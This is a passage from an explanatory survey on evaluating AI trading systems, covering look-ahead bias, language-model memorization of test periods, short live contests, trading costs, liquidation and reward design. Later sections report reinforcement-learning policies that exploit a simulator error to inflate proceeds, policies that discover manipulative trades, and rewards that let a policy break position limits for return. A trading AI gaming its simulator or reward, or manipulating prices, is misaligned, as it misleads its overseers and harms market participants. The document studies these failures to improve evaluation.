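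A builder can avoid most of the correction by writing down one strategy before looking at any results, because with a single trial there is no choosing the luckiest result. A strategy tested fairly in this way can still lose money. Gencay did this with his own trading system, a set of weekly rules that he tested on gold. The system had earned 34% between 2007 and 2016, but it lost 13% over the next nine years, while gold returned 257%.

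All of these corrections assume that each backtest is valid. Gencay deliberately included a strategy that used the next day's return, and it passed the deflated test with a perfect score of 1.00.

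## Information from the future, and tests on prices not yet known

A backtest has look-ahead bias when it uses information that was not available at the time of the simulated trade. A strategy that uses the next day's return, for example, will pass every correction for luck, because its profits don't come from luck. The bias is rarely deliberate. It usually comes from the data, but it can also come from what a language model learned in training.

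Zhu and Cai write the condition for a valid backtest as

Iₜ ∩ Fₜ₊₁ = ∅

Iₜ is everything the system uses for its decision at time t, Fₜ₊₁ is everything that became observable only afterwards, and the equation means that the two do not overlap. Holding back a test period is not enough to satisfy this condition, because the accounts, the list of companies, the scaling of the inputs, the examples in a prompt and the model's weights can all carry later information into a test period that the builder never touched.

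### How later information gets into the data

Company accounts are a common source of information from the future. Suppose a quarter ends on 31 March and the company publishes its results in early May. If a database files the earnings under 31 March, a backtest can trade on them five weeks before the public knew them. The database may also hold only the latest version of the figures, so a backtest for 2019 would use numbers the company corrected in 2020. Avoiding both errors requires the original figures and the date each became public.

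News data has a similar problem over shorter periods. Xia and colleagues point out that timestamps often record when a publisher released an item, which can be before a trading system could have read it. A few minutes' difference hardly matters to a fund that trades monthly, but it can account for all the profit of a system that trades on headlines.

Survivorship bias comes from testing only on companies or coins that still exist. Suppose an investor puts equal amounts into ten tokens. Three go to zero and the other seven gain 30%, so the investor loses 9%. A researcher who later downloads price histories for the tokens an exchange still lists will find only the seven survivors and measure a gain of 30%. The bias also affects training, because a model trained only on survivors has no examples of a token collapsing for good and may learn that buying after a crash is safe.

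Leaving one coin out of a test can change the result noticeably. The ten coins in the 2022 crypto experiment by Gort and colleagues did not include Luna, one of the largest cryptocurrencies in April 2022. Luna lost practically all its value in May, during the test period. With Luna as an eleventh coin, the equal-weight portfolio would have lost about 52.5% instead of 47.8%.

Scaling can also leak future information, and this is easier to overlook. Neural networks train better when their inputs lie in a similar range, so builders often rescale prices so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If a coin traded between 10 and 100 dollars over the whole sample, a price of 19 becomes 0.1. Early in the sample, when the coin has never traded above 20, that 0.1 reveals that it will later reach several times its current price. The builder should calculate the range from past prices only,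 even though some later prices will then fall outside it.

Crypto data can let future information into a backtest in further ways. Researchers may apply a perpetual future's current funding rules to years when the venue used different ones, or choose coins by their later trading volume. Blockchain records carry exact times, but the labels analysts attach to addresses may not. If investigators identify a hacker's wallet in June, a backtest for March must treat that wallet as unknown.

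### Two published results that did not survive correction

Peer reviewers can also miss look-ahead bias. In December 2023 the *Journal of Financial Economics* published a study in which machine learning selected mutual funds with an alpha of 2.4% a year after costs. Alpha is the return left after accounting for exposure to the market and other known sources of risk. A later replication found a coding error. In *Machine Learning and Fund Characteristics Help to Select Mutual Funds*, a notice attached to the study's replication files, Santos, DeMiguel and colleagues (2026) confirm that their program updated the portfolio's weights with returns from month r + 1 instead of month r.

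For example, a portfolio starts with 50 dollars in each of two funds. In the first month Fund A gains 10% and Fund B loses 10%, and in the second month the reverse happens.

| Weights for month 2 based on | Weight of A | Weight of B | Portfolio return in month 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 returns (correct) | 55% | 45% | −1% |
| Month 2 returns (the error) | 45% | 55% | +1% |

The error moves money towards the funds that are about to do better. This raises the monthly return above that of an equally weighted portfolio by roughly the variance of that month's returns across the funds. If those returns have a standard deviation of 3.4%, the error adds 0.12 percentage points a month, or about 1.4 a year. Swedroe's *Machine Learning Can't Pick Winning Funds* reports that correcting it lowered the returns of the best algorithms by 1.37 to 1.42 percentage points a year, and that none of them kept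 a statistically significant advantage. The replication also found survivorship bias in the original study.

Santos and colleagues accept that the correction removes the alpha of the portfolio that only buys funds. A long-short portfolio, which buys the funds the model rates highly and sells short the ones it rates poorly, keeps its alpha, but investors cannot normally sell mutual funds short. Santos and colleagues also say they can restore the original result with quarterly data, quarterly rebalancing and a different way of choosing hyperparameters. That may be right, but they made these changes after the first version had failed, so the changes amount to another round of search.

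In the second case, the return was larger. Van Binsbergen, Han and Lopez-Lira (2023), in *Man versus Machine Learning*, used a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict the errors in analysts' earnings forecasts. Trading on these predictions earned an alpha of 1.54% a month, or more than 18% a year. The alpha's t-statistic, its distance from zero in standard errors, was 5.84. A single strategy without skill would do that well less than once in a hundred million attempts, so the result would have passed almost any correction for the number of trials.

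Zhang, Zhu and Linnainmaa (2025), in *Man versus Machine Learning Revisited*, attribute the result to look-ahead bias. When they removed the bias, the alpha disappeared, and other machine learning models, alone or in combination, did not restore it. Simple linear models forecast just as accurately and made better trading profits. Zhu and Cai describe the error as a timing error in the predictors. They add that the *Review of Financial Studies*, which had published both papers, issued an expression of concern about the original in 2026, a notice that warns readers about an article without retracting it.

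These corrections took about two years to appear, even though both studies were prominent and other researchers had a professional interest in checking them. A backtest inside a firm or in a seller's brochure gets much less scrutiny.

### When the model remembers the test period

A language model adds a source of look-ahead bias that cleaning the test data cannot remove. Suppose a researcher tests a trading agent on news from 2021, using a model trained on text up to 2024. The prompt contains only what people knew in 2021, but the model's training text described how the year turned out. The model's answer may look like a forecast even when it is drawn from that text.

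Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, tested for look-ahead bias with events that nobody could have predicted from the information provided. For example, an earnings call in the autumn of 2019 gives no reason to expect a pandemic, so a model that lists one among the company's risks must be drawing on later text. The researchers found the bias both in predicting companies' risk factors from earnings calls and in predicting election winners from candidates' biographies.

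The most direct evidence for financial data comes from *The Memorization Problem*, in which Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) found that language models can recall exact economic and financial values from before their training cutoff. Telling the model to ignore everything after a certain date did not solve the problem, as its forecasts remained as accurate as recall. Masking names and other identifying details also failed.

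Masking a company's name fails because the rest of the text can still identify the company. The headline "Chief executive of Company X resigns days after carmaker admits cheating on emissions tests" hides the name, but anyone who followed the news in 2015 will recognise Volkswagen, and a model trained on millions of articles from that period needs fewer clues. Removing those details as well would leave little news to trade on.

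Lopez-Lira and colleagues make a stronger argument that does not depend on how well any particular mask works. If a model has seen the outcome, an observer cannot tell from a correct forecast alone whether it came from skill or memory. Failing to get a model to recite a number doesn't show that the model hasn't memorized it, because what researchers can extract is only a lower bound on what the model has stored.

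A model that has memorized only a few past price moves can produce a good backtest. If it has memorized whether a share rose or fell on one trading day in twenty and guesses at random on the others, it will be right on 52.5% of days, which looks like modest skill. On the memorized days it earns the average size of a daily move, about 0.8 standard deviations if returns follow a normal curve. Its average return over all days is then 0.04 standard deviations, which gives an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.63 before costs. If it has memorized one day in ten, the ratio is about 1.3.

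*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) offers a way to measure the problem. In simplified form, its model of a contaminated forecast is

forecast = what the text justifies + γ × L × the later surprise

L is how strongly the model has memorised a given company and period, on a scale from 0 to 1, and γ is how much that memory affects its forecasts. The paper measures L without using the outcome, and the measure falls sharply for periods after the training cutoff, as it should if it reflects memory. If a model's forecasts are better where L is higher, memory is probably helping. This comparison can show that a backtest is contaminated, but it can't show that one is clean, for the reason Lopez-Lira and colleagues give.

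Time-series foundation models have the same weakness. They learn from large collections of numerical sequences and can then forecast a new series without further training. Zhu and Cai warn that such a collection may include prices from the intended test period, perhaps in altered or duplicated form, and that outsiders can seldom check. Training the model further on old data does not remove what it has already learned. *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (2026) examines look-ahead bias in pretrained forecasting models.

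### Models trained only on the past

One remedy is to train models only on text from before the decisions being tested. Kelly, Malamud and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) of web text, filtered by date. They saved monthly versions covering 2013 to 2024. To test a decision in March 2018, a researcher uses a version whose text ends before that month, then moves to the next version as the backtest advances.

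Restricting the training text could make a model worse. On tests of language understanding and common sense, the restricted models came close to well-known open models of similar size, such as Gemma-3-4B, but remained behind on several tasks. The models' embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Portfolios built from these embeddings had positive Sharpe ratios and performed almost as well as portfolios from models trained on text from the whole period.

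This is good evidence that text contains useful information about returns, and that memory does not explain all the earlier results. He, Lv and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, where they found only a modest look-ahead bias when predicting returns from news. The estimated bias depends on the comparison, though. A later version of their model, trained to follow instructions, had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95 in a portfolio test where a conventional model reached 1.76. At least 54% of the conventional model's Sharpe ratio could therefore be achieved without leakage. The rest may come from memory or from the conventional model's greater ability, and the test can't separate the two.

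Neither result shows that the trading agents people now use are free of information from the future. A model with 4 billion parameters is far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and a larger model may both reason better and have memorized more. Researchers also bring their own knowledge of later events to the test. The person who writes the prompt and chooses the risk limits for a model trained on text up to 2018 still knows about the 2020 crash.

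A cheaper method is to test an existing model on events after its training cutoff. Zhu and Cai describe a study of this kind by Lopez-Lira and Tang, who had GPT models classify news headlines. The answers helped predict later price moves, especially for smaller companies and bad news, and memory cannot explain that result. It is less certain that traders could profit from these predictions, because part of the price reaction happens before anyone can trade and small companies' shares are expensive to trade.

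### Retesting the published agents

Many papers on trading agents report good results from tests on short periods and a few well-known shares. Li, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, reran such strategies over two decades and more than 100 shares, using a framework called FINSABER. The reported advantages shrank considerably. The agents were too cautious in rising markets, where they earned less than a passive investor, and too aggressive in falling ones, where they lost heavily. These poor results are more convincing because much of that history was in the models' training data, so memory should have helped them.

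*Profit Mirage* (2025) found that agents' high backtested returns vanished once the test moved past the model's training period. Memorization would produce such a drop, but a change in the market at the same time could also explain it. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* and *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, both from November 2026, state their conclusions in their titles. The second concerns trading around earnings announcements and bad news.

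Readers often can't tell whether a published agent had these problems. The first version of the survey by Xia and colleagues, from May 2026, covered 77 studies. Only 19 described a system that produced trading decisions and evaluated them in a closed loop (a backtest, simulation or live market). Of these 19, two reported splitting the data in time order, one gave an explicit model of transaction costs, and one explained how it had chosen its assets or dealt with survivorship. Fifteen received the lowest grade for reproducibility, and none received the highest.

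Reporting is much better in the 61 studies added in the survey's expanded edition. Of these, 48 reported a time-consistent split and 46 reported costs. Xia and colleagues caution that they searched for and coded the two groups differently, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. Even a study that reports a proper split can use a model whose training text covered the test period.

### Deciding before the price exists

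A prospective test avoids these problems because it records the model's decisions before the prices used to evaluate them exist, so no information about the outcome can reach the model or its builder. To make such a record trustworthy, Zhu and Cai propose a public ledger in which researchers can add entries but not change or delete them. Before each outcome, it would record the versions of the model and data, a digital fingerprint of the prompt or policy, the intended holdings and the time. It would also record missed decisions and rejected orders. If the builder changed the model, a new record would begin, so that nobody could credit the new model with the old one's results.

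The existing tests meet this standard to different degrees. StockBench, by Chen and colleagues (2025), is still a backtest, but it covers a period after the models it tests were trained. Agents received daily prices, company fundamentals and news, and traded shares of large American companies in a simulated account over about four months of 2025. Most struggled to beat an investor who simply held the shares, although several did. The design prevents models from relying on remembered prices, but it does not prevent selection, since a builder can rerun the same four months until an agent does well. It also needs new data whenever a new model comes out.

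DeepFund, by Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), connected nine leading models to current market data and had them manage simulated funds in real time. Even DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, among the strongest models at the time, lost money. Agent Market Arena, by Qian and colleagues (2026), tested several agent designs on live share and cryptocurrency prices, running each design with different language models. An agent's design affected its results more than its language model did. Trading contests are therefore a poor way to rank language models, because the results also depend on the prompt, the memory and the risk rules.

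*AI Managed Household Portfolios* (2026), by Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan, is probably the most useful study for an ordinary investor. Every day, they collected stock recommendations from language models before anyone knew the outcomes. According to Zhu and Cai, the recommendations favoured large, fast-growing companies with heavy media coverage and shares that had recently risen. Neither a buy-and-hold portfolio nor an actively traded one earned a statistically significant abnormal return after adjustment for the shares' characteristics. The study is preliminary and used prompts suited to private investors, so it is weaker evidence about professional systems.

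The adjustment matters because an agent can earn a good return simply by taking more market risk. A basic version is the regression

portfolio return = α + β × market return + noise

with both returns measured above the risk-free rate. β (beta) is how strongly the portfolio moves with the market, and α is the alpha. Suppose an agent earns 12% while the market earns 10%, and its beta is 1.3. Market exposure alone should have earned it 13%, so its alpha is −1%. An investor could have done better by holding an index fund with a little borrowed money.

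A simulated account usually trades at the displayed price, never moves that price, and never misses a trade because someone else took it first. Alpha Arena, a contest run by the company Nof1, avoided these simplifications by using real money. In October 2025 it gave six language models 10,000 dollars each to trade perpetual futures on popular cryptocurrencies for about two and a half weeks. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max won with a gain of about 22%, and DeepSeek's model gained about 5%. The other four lost between roughly 30% and 60%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 finished last. The next round, in November, switched to American shares, so it did not repeat the first test.

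### How little a few weeks can establish

Alpha Arena's ranking is almost no evidence of skill, even though the accounts traded real money. An account with an annual volatility of 100%, which is easy to reach by trading crypto with leverage, has a standard deviation of about 22% over 17 days, so the winner's gain was an ordinary fluctuation. The best of six independent accounts without any skill should finish about 1.27 standard deviations above average, a gain of 27% before costs. The six accounts traded the same coins and were not fully independent, which lowers that figure, but the heavy losses suggest that some were more volatile than 100% a year, which raises it.

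Other short contests have the same problem, because the 1/√y rule for backtests, where y is the length in years, also applies to live results.

| Length of test | Standard error of the annual Sharpe ratio | True ratio needed to reach two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 17 days of crypto trading | 4.6 | 9.3 |
| Four months of share trading | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| One year | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Four years | 0.5 | 1.0 |

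It takes four years of results to tell a very good strategy, with a true Sharpe ratio of 1, from luck, and by then its language model will be long out of date. The models in DeepFund and Alpha Arena's first season already have much stronger successors. Those successors may trade better, but neither the old contests nor a new one lasting a few weeks can show it. Language models also add noise, because the same model with the same prompt may make different trades on a second run, and a contest with one account per model records only one run.

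A test can produce evidence faster if it scores many separate forecasts. Suppose a model predicts each day which of 500 shares will do better than the market. Twenty days give 10,000 forecasts, and if they were independent, a success rate of 51% would be two standard errors above chance. Shares in the same industry move together, so the number of independent forecasts is much smaller, but it is still far larger than the number of account returns. But a better forecast may not be a profitable trade. As an example, Zhu and Cai cite a 2026 study by Koijen and Levy in which AI agents explained close to 20% of the variation in returns around earnings announcements, compared with about 8% for a standard benchmark. The agents explained price moves as they happened, and much of each move may be over before anyone can buy.

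### What the public record shows about profit

Zhu and Cai conclude that no general AI method has a public record of lasting profits after costs. Their standard is demanding, since the profits must also remain after adjustment for a stated set of risks and hold up in a prospective or independent test. Up to the end of August 2026, there was little audited trading with real money on record, and the prospective evidence was mixed.

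In large historical studies of American shares, decision trees and neural networks predicted returns better than linear models, and some systems that learned to choose portfolios directly also did well. Economists disagree about how much of this predictability is real. One replication found that most of 452 published patterns in share returns failed the usual statistical test, while another, using different definitions, samples and thresholds, reproduced almost all of 319. The same uncertainty applies to what a learning system learns from such patterns.

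Wide use isn't evidence of profit either. In July 2026 the American broker Robinhood reported that customers had opened nearly 100,000 accounts for trading by AI agents, holding more than 100 million dollars in total, or about 1,000 dollars per account. Zhu and Cai note that the figures don't show how many accounts were active or profitable.

The main caveat to their verdict is that trading firms keep successful systems private, so the absence of public proof is weak evidence about what such firms earn. It is much stronger evidence about products sold to the public, because their sellers have every reason to publish a good audited record if they have one. Even if a private firm does make money, a published method with a similar design may not, because the firm's profit may come from its data or its low trading costs.

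## What simulators and reward functions leave out

Trading costs can turn a correct forecast into a loss, and many simulators leave most of them out. This omission makes a backtest misleading, but it does more damage in reinforcement learning, where the policy trains inside the simulator and tends to find its flaws by trial and error. The reward function can cause similar problems, because the policy maximises the reward it receives even if that reward doesn't measure what its builder intended.

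### Prices that do not react

Most trading policies learn from replayed historical data. According to *A Review of Reinforcement Learning in Financial Applications* (2024), most papers on portfolio choice assume that the system's trades barely affect the market, so the simulator only has to update the system's own cash and holdings. In the simulator that Gort and colleagues built, for example, the policy trades at the prices it has just observed, and the simulator then looks up the next prices in the data. Those prices are the same no matter how much the policy bought.

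According to *Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Management* (2019), such assumptions are realistic if trading volume is high enough. Replaying historical prices also lets a builder compare thousands of policies on the same data. But that data can't show how other traders would have responded to a policy's orders, because those orders were never sent.

### From a correct forecast to a loss

For one round trip (a purchase and the later sale), the net return is the price move minus fees, spread, market impact, delay and financing. Suppose the midpoint between bid and ask rises by 0.04% on average between a policy's purchases and its sales. The venue charges 0.04% per order and the spread is 0.02%, so a round trip costs 0.10% and the policy loses 0.06%. With 10,000 dollars per trade and ten round trips a day, it loses 1,800 dollars in 30 days. A simulator without costs would show a gain of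 1,200 dollars, and training in it would reward more frequent trading.

A trader who posts a limit order at the bid and waits for a seller earns half the spread instead of paying it, usually at a lower fee. But Borrageiro, Firoozye and Barucca (2022) point out in *The Recurrent Reinforcement Learning Crypto Agent* that such an order may never fill. The policy misses the profit if the price rises at once, as it forecast, and is left with a losing position if the price falls and the order fills. Borrageiro and colleagues found that earlier papers usually assumed orders were certain to execute at closing prices. One of these papers reported tenfold returns after fees of 0.25%, but left out the spread.

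Delay reduces how much of a price move a trade can capture. If half of the 0.04% rise happens before the order arrives, only 0.02% is left to earn. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Quantitative Algorithmic Trading* (2021) notes that delays tend to jump when markets are busy, which is also when exchanges limit requests and reject orders. A simulator with a constant delay will therefore overestimate profits at those times.

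Orders may also fill only in part, leaving the system with a different portfolio from the one it chose. Selling short requires borrowed shares, which can be expensive or unavailable. At a borrowing fee of 10% a year, a short position held for a month costs about 0.8% before trading costs.

*Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) measured the effect of such assumptions on language-model agents. With ideal execution, the average return was 48.6% and 96.5% of the order volume filled. More realistic execution lowered the return to 42.3% and the fill rate to 87.6%. With added delays, they were 33.0% and 72.2%. These are averages over only three random seeds. The Sharpe ratio with ideal execution was 8.9, which is far too high to be credible, so the simulation was probably too easy in other ways as well.

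Some tests still leave out trading costs altogether. *TradeTrap* (2025), which measures how agents respond to false news and other attacks, replays share prices without fees or slippage. This is acceptable for comparing an agent before and after an attack, but the returns are not evidence that the agent would be profitable.

### Why a strategy can work small and fail large

Fees grow in proportion to the order, but market impact grows faster. A standard approximation is the square-root rule:

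impact ≈ Y × σ × √(Q / V)

Q is the size of the order, V is the asset's daily trading volume, σ is its daily volatility and Y is a constant near 1. If a venue's reported volume is partly fake, V is too high and the formula understates the cost.

Suppose a share has a daily volume of 100 million dollars and a volatility of 2%. A policy correctly forecasts a 0.5% rise, and fees and spread cost 0.1%. The table sets Y to 1 and counts impact once per round trip.

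| Order | Impact | Net return | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.02% | 0.38% | $38 |
| $1 million | 0.20% | 0.20% | $2,000 |
| $4 million | 0.40% | 0% | $0 |
| $10 million | 0.63% | −0.23% | −$23,000 |

The most profitable order is about 1.8 million dollars and earns roughly 2,400 dollars. A larger fund cannot make more from this forecast, however accurate it is. A replay simulator that ignores market impact would show a profit of 40,000 dollars on a ten-million-dollar order. Charging a fixed percentage for impact is not enough, because, as Zhu and Cai note, the percentage should rise with order size.

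### Funding and liquidation

Perpetual futures need their own profit formula. In a simplified version from Zhu and Cai, a position of q coins earns

profit = q(P₁ − P₀) − q·P₀·f − trading costs − liquidation loss

P₀ and P₁ are the prices at the start and end of the period, and f is the funding rate. When f is positive, buyers pay it and short sellers receive it.

The buyer in the earlier example bought 100 coins at 100 dollars each on a margin of 1,000 dollars, which is tenfold leverage. If the venue required a remaining margin of 0.5% of the position's value instead of 5%, a price fall of about 9.5% would trigger liquidation. At a price P, the remaining margin is 1,000 − 100 × (100 − P) and the required margin is 0.005 × 100 × P. The two are equal at P = 9,000/99.5 = 90.45.

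If the price drops to 90 overnight and closes the next day at 103, a backtest on closing prices records a profit of 300 dollars, or 30% of the margin. The real account loses 955 dollars when the venue forces a sale at 90.45 during the drop, and the venue may keep some or all of the remaining 45 dollars as a liquidation fee. The sale can also go through below 90.45, especially when the venue is closing many accounts at once.

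In general, a leveraged purchase reaches liquidation at

P = P₀ × (1 − 1/L) / (1 − m)

where L is the leverage and m is the required margin as a share of the position. With m at 0.5%, fivefold leverage survives a fall of up to 19.6%, but twentyfold leverage survives only 4.5%. A policy trained without liquidation sees only the benefit of leverage, because each doubling also doubles the profit on every rising day.

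Funding payments reduce the fall in price needed to trigger liquidation. At 0.01% every eight hours, the buyer pays about 90 dollars over 30 days. If this comes out of the margin, a fall of 8.6% is enough to trigger liquidation. Adding each day's lowest price to the backtest would catch many liquidations, but venues usually apply the liquidation rule to a mark price, which they calculate partly from an index of prices elsewhere. An accurate test needs the history of that mark price and the margin rules in force at the time.

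Collecting funding carries a related risk. A trader can buy a coin and sell the same amount of its perpetual future, so that price changes roughly cancel out and the trader keeps the funding payments. But if the price rises by about 9.5%, a short position with tenfold leverage faces liquidation, and the gain on the coin may be on another exchange, where it can't serve as margin. Zhu and Cai cite research that links high funding income to scarce arbitrage capital and crash risk. The income is partly payment for bearing that risk, which a simulator without liquidation leaves out.

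### Orders that fail or arrive in the wrong order

Many blockchain exchanges have no order book. Traders swap one asset for another in a shared pool, and a formula sets the price. For a pool with x coins and y dollars, someone who sells q coins receives

dollars received = y × γq / (x + γq)

where γ is the share of the order left after the pool's fee, for example 0.997. In a pool of 1,000 coins and 2 million dollars, the starting price is 2,000 dollars. Selling 10 coins brings in 19,743 dollars, 1.3% less than at the starting price. Selling 100 coins brings in 181,322, which is 9.3% less. A simulator can calculate this impact exactly if it knows what the pool will contain when the trade goes through.

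However, the pool can change before a trade goes through. Pending transactions are often public, and an attacker can place one order before the trader's and another after it, which traders call a sandwich attack. Without pool fees, the seller of 10 coins should receive 19,802 dollars. If an attacker sells 50 coins first, the price falls and the seller gets only 17,969 dollars. The attacker then buys back the 50 coins for 1,833 dollars less than the first sale brought in, which is exactly what the seller lost. The attack is profitable if that amount exceeds the attacker's fees, including gas, the charge for putting a transaction on the blockchain.

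If the seller sets a minimum price, the attack makes the transaction fail, and the seller keeps the coins but still pays gas. A policy that earns 5 dollars after costs on each success and loses 2 dollars on each failure will lose money overall if more than five in seven attempts fail. A simulator built only from completed trades leaves out those failures. Even a policy that forecasts pool prices well may have to spend most of its profit on fees to get its transactions in ahead of competitors.

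### How policies exploit the simulator

Zhu and Cai name three shortcuts a policy can learn from replayed data. One is to trade at prices nobody could get. Suppose a share's bid stays at 99.98 and its ask at 100.02. The recorded closing price is that of the last trade, so it alternates between the two. A policy can learn to buy after a close of 99.98 and sell after one of 100.02, earning 0.04% each time. In the market, it would have to buy at 100.02 and sell at 99.98, losing 0.04% each time.

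Scaling the reward with future data creates another shortcut. Suppose a simulator divides each day's profit by the volatility of the whole month, including later days. If the policy can see its previous reward, it can use an unusually small reward for an ordinary gain as a sign of volatility ahead. Cleaning the price data would not remove this leak.

The last shortcut is high turnover. In a simulator that ignores price impact, a policy can move its whole portfolio in and out of a thinly traded coin every few minutes, at prices that its own orders would have changed in a real market.

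*Empirical Limits of Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning versus Gas-Aware Routing* (Gautam B., 2026) documents a case in which policies exploited a simulator error. The task was to sell an amount of cryptocurrency equal to 20% of a pool's depth within 20 blocks. In every block, a simulated attacker checked whether a sandwich attack would be profitable. If the policy had coins left at the end, the simulator sold them in a single transaction but mistakenly did not run the attacker on that sale.

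PPO policies learned to hold back their coins and let the simulator sell them at the end. Gautam B. then applied the attacker to the final sale as well and retested the same policies. The table gives average proceeds over five random seeds in USDC, a token worth about one dollar. The risk penalty is the weight on conditional value at risk, a measure of average loss in the worst cases.

| Risk penalty | Proceeds with the error | After the correction | Change |
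|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 167,757 | 46,845 | −72% |
| 0.1 | 159,229 | 51,095 | −68% |
| 0.3 | 167,900 | 52,795 | −69% |
| 1 | 168,359 | 37,387 | −78% |
| 3 | 168,406 | 19,792 | −88% |

In the table, policies with the largest risk penalty exploited the error most consistently, with a standard deviation across seeds of only 22 USDC, and lost the most after the correction. Gautam B. concludes that stronger penalties favoured the exploit, since a sale without an attacker has predictable proceeds. That conclusion is broader than the table supports, because policies without any penalty exploited the error almost as fully. Because risk was measured inside the simulator, the measure could not include a risk that the simulator left out.

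The repair took one line of code. Gautam B. then trained new policies to sell a smaller amount, 10% of the pool. The best policy averaged 46,542 USDC. Selling in equal slices brought in 37,847, and a simple rule that sold as much as possible without attracting an attack made 58,786. That rule relied on exact information about when the attacker would strike, which no real trader has. The simulation also exaggerated swings in gas prices, and the policies could not set a minimum price. The exploit is clear, but these results are therefore a poor guide to real proceeds.

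Adding market impact to a simulator can create a new loophole. Suppose each order moves the price permanently by one cent times the square root of its size. A policy buys nine shares one at a time, which raises the price from 100.00 to 100.09 at an average cost of 100.05. It then sells all nine in one order, which lowers the price by only three cents, to 100.06. Even if every order trades at the price after its own impact, the policy makes a nine-cent profit that comes only from the impact formula.

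Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, tested whether a policy could find such a trade without knowing the formula. Their simulated market combined this kind of curved permanent impact with a temporary cost that grew with each order. After 500 training episodes, the policy bought for 20 steps and sold everything in the last one. Buying first is weak evidence of discovery, because the reward as printed counts the value of a purchase as a gain. When the researchers reversed that sign, the policy sold first.

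At an intermediate level of volatility, the learned strategy made money and beat a method that knew the form of the impact but had to estimate its parameters. At a volatility taken from real Microsoft shares, no method made a statistically significant profit. If a real market reacted this way, the same trades could amount to manipulation. Otherwise, the strategy would have learned to exploit an error in the simulator and would lose money.

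### What different rewards encourage

Any reward calculated from past data can miss a danger that does not appear in that data. For example, a policy might earn 0.1% on an average day, with a standard deviation of 0.5%, but lose 60% of its capital on one day in 500. A year of training data has a 48% chance of containing no such day.

| Measure | A year without the crash | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
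| Average daily return | 0.10% | −0.02% |
| Annual Sharpe ratio | 3.8 | −0.1 |
| Average loss on the worst 5% of days | 0.9% | 3.3% |
| Largest fall from a peak | About 5% | At least 60% |

Rewarding a policy for raw profit trains it to take whatever exposure was profitable in training. If the market rose, the easiest way to earn more is to hold more of it, with leverage if the simulator allows. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* describes the same problem in language-model agents. Changing their prompts and account rules affected how much stock they held rather than which stocks they picked, so higher returns did not mean better decisions.

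The Sharpe ratio rewards steady gains, so it favors strategies like the one in the table, which resemble selling insurance. It can also reward a very large gain less than a smaller one. Borrageiro and colleagues explain that when a policy's reward is the change in its Sharpe ratio, the reward peaks at a return of b/a, where a is the average return and b is the average squared return. If returns average 0.1% a day with a standard deviation of 1%, the peak is at 10.1%, so a daily gain of 15% earns a smaller reward than one of 10%.

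A drawdown penalty, based on the fall from the previous peak, encourages a policy to cut losses early. The penalty may not capture a plunge that reverses before the end of the time step. If it depends only on the largest fall so far, it also doesn't increase for smaller falls that come later, so a policy that has already had a 20% drawdown can risk a separate 19% drawdown without further penalty.

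Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst cases, for example the worst 5%. A typical objective is

average return − λ × CVaR

where λ sets how strongly the policy should avoid large losses. Unlike the standard deviation, CVaR does not penalise large gains, and it encourages a policy to avoid trades with a bad tail. But few observations determine it. In a year of daily data, the worst 5% are about 18 days, and if none of them is a crash, the estimate may be much too low. In Gautam B.'s corrected simulator, every positive weight on CVaR reduced average proceeds by more than 10,000 USDC and brought no visible improvement in the trade-off between return and risk.

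Builders often combine these aims. Hoque and colleagues give a general reward that adds return and compliance with rules and subtracts risk and cost, each with its own weight. The weights then determine how much return is enough to offset breaking a rule. If exceeding a position limit lowers the compliance term by 100 points and raises the return term by 150, the policy will exceed the limit.

A hard constraint removes the forbidden action. *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) tested this in a simulated market with a policy that could place orders but not cancel them. The policy could not learn spoofing, which means misleading others by placing orders one intends to cancel, and it still made a profit. The drawback is that honest traders also need to cancel orders when news arrives. A constraint also covers only the quantity it specifies, so a policy that may put at most 10% into any one coin can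 still hold ten coins that all crash together.

*Extending Deep Reinforcement Learning Frameworks in Cryptocurrency Market Making* (2020) compared several reward functions for a program that quoted prices to buyers and sellers of Bitcoin, and found that none was clearly best. On 19 January 2020, Bitcoin fell more than 5% in less than 200 seconds, and every version of the program lost between 5% and 10%.

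### Training with costs in the objective

Including costs during training can change what a model learns. Suppose one signal predicts a gain of 0.2% over one day, and another predicts 0.02% a day for two months. If a round trip costs 0.3%, trading on the first signal loses 0.1% each time, while trading on the second earns about 0.9%. A model trained to forecast tomorrow's return will still rank the first signal higher.

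*Machine Learning and the Implementable Efficient Frontier* (Jensen, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) found that machine-learning portfolios had poor net returns when their models ignored trading costs. Learning the portfolio weights directly, with costs in the objective, gave better net results. This is good evidence for the training method, but the costs were simulated, and a wrong cost formula would train the model to make the wrong trades.

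Cong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *AlphaPortfolio*, also skip the forecast and use reinforcement learning to build share portfolios directly. Their method can optimize objectives that are not a sum of per-step rewards, such as the Sharpe ratio over a whole period. The current version also shows how to include transaction costs and other objectives. An earlier draft (Cong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) reported an out-of-sample Sharpe ratio above 2. That is impressive, but it comes from historical data, and Zhu and Cai caution that it depends on the chosen shares, the cost assumptions and how much searching went into the final design.

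The crypto results are mixed. Borrageiro and colleagues trained a policy on BitMEX's Bitcoin perpetual future, using prices every five minutes over almost five years. Before the adjustment for risk, its reward was

reward = (position × price change) − (half the spread × change in position) − (funding rate × position)

The test also included an exchange fee of 0.05% on each trade. The policy returned just under 350% in total. Its information ratio, which resembles a Sharpe ratio but measures returns against a benchmark, was 1.46.

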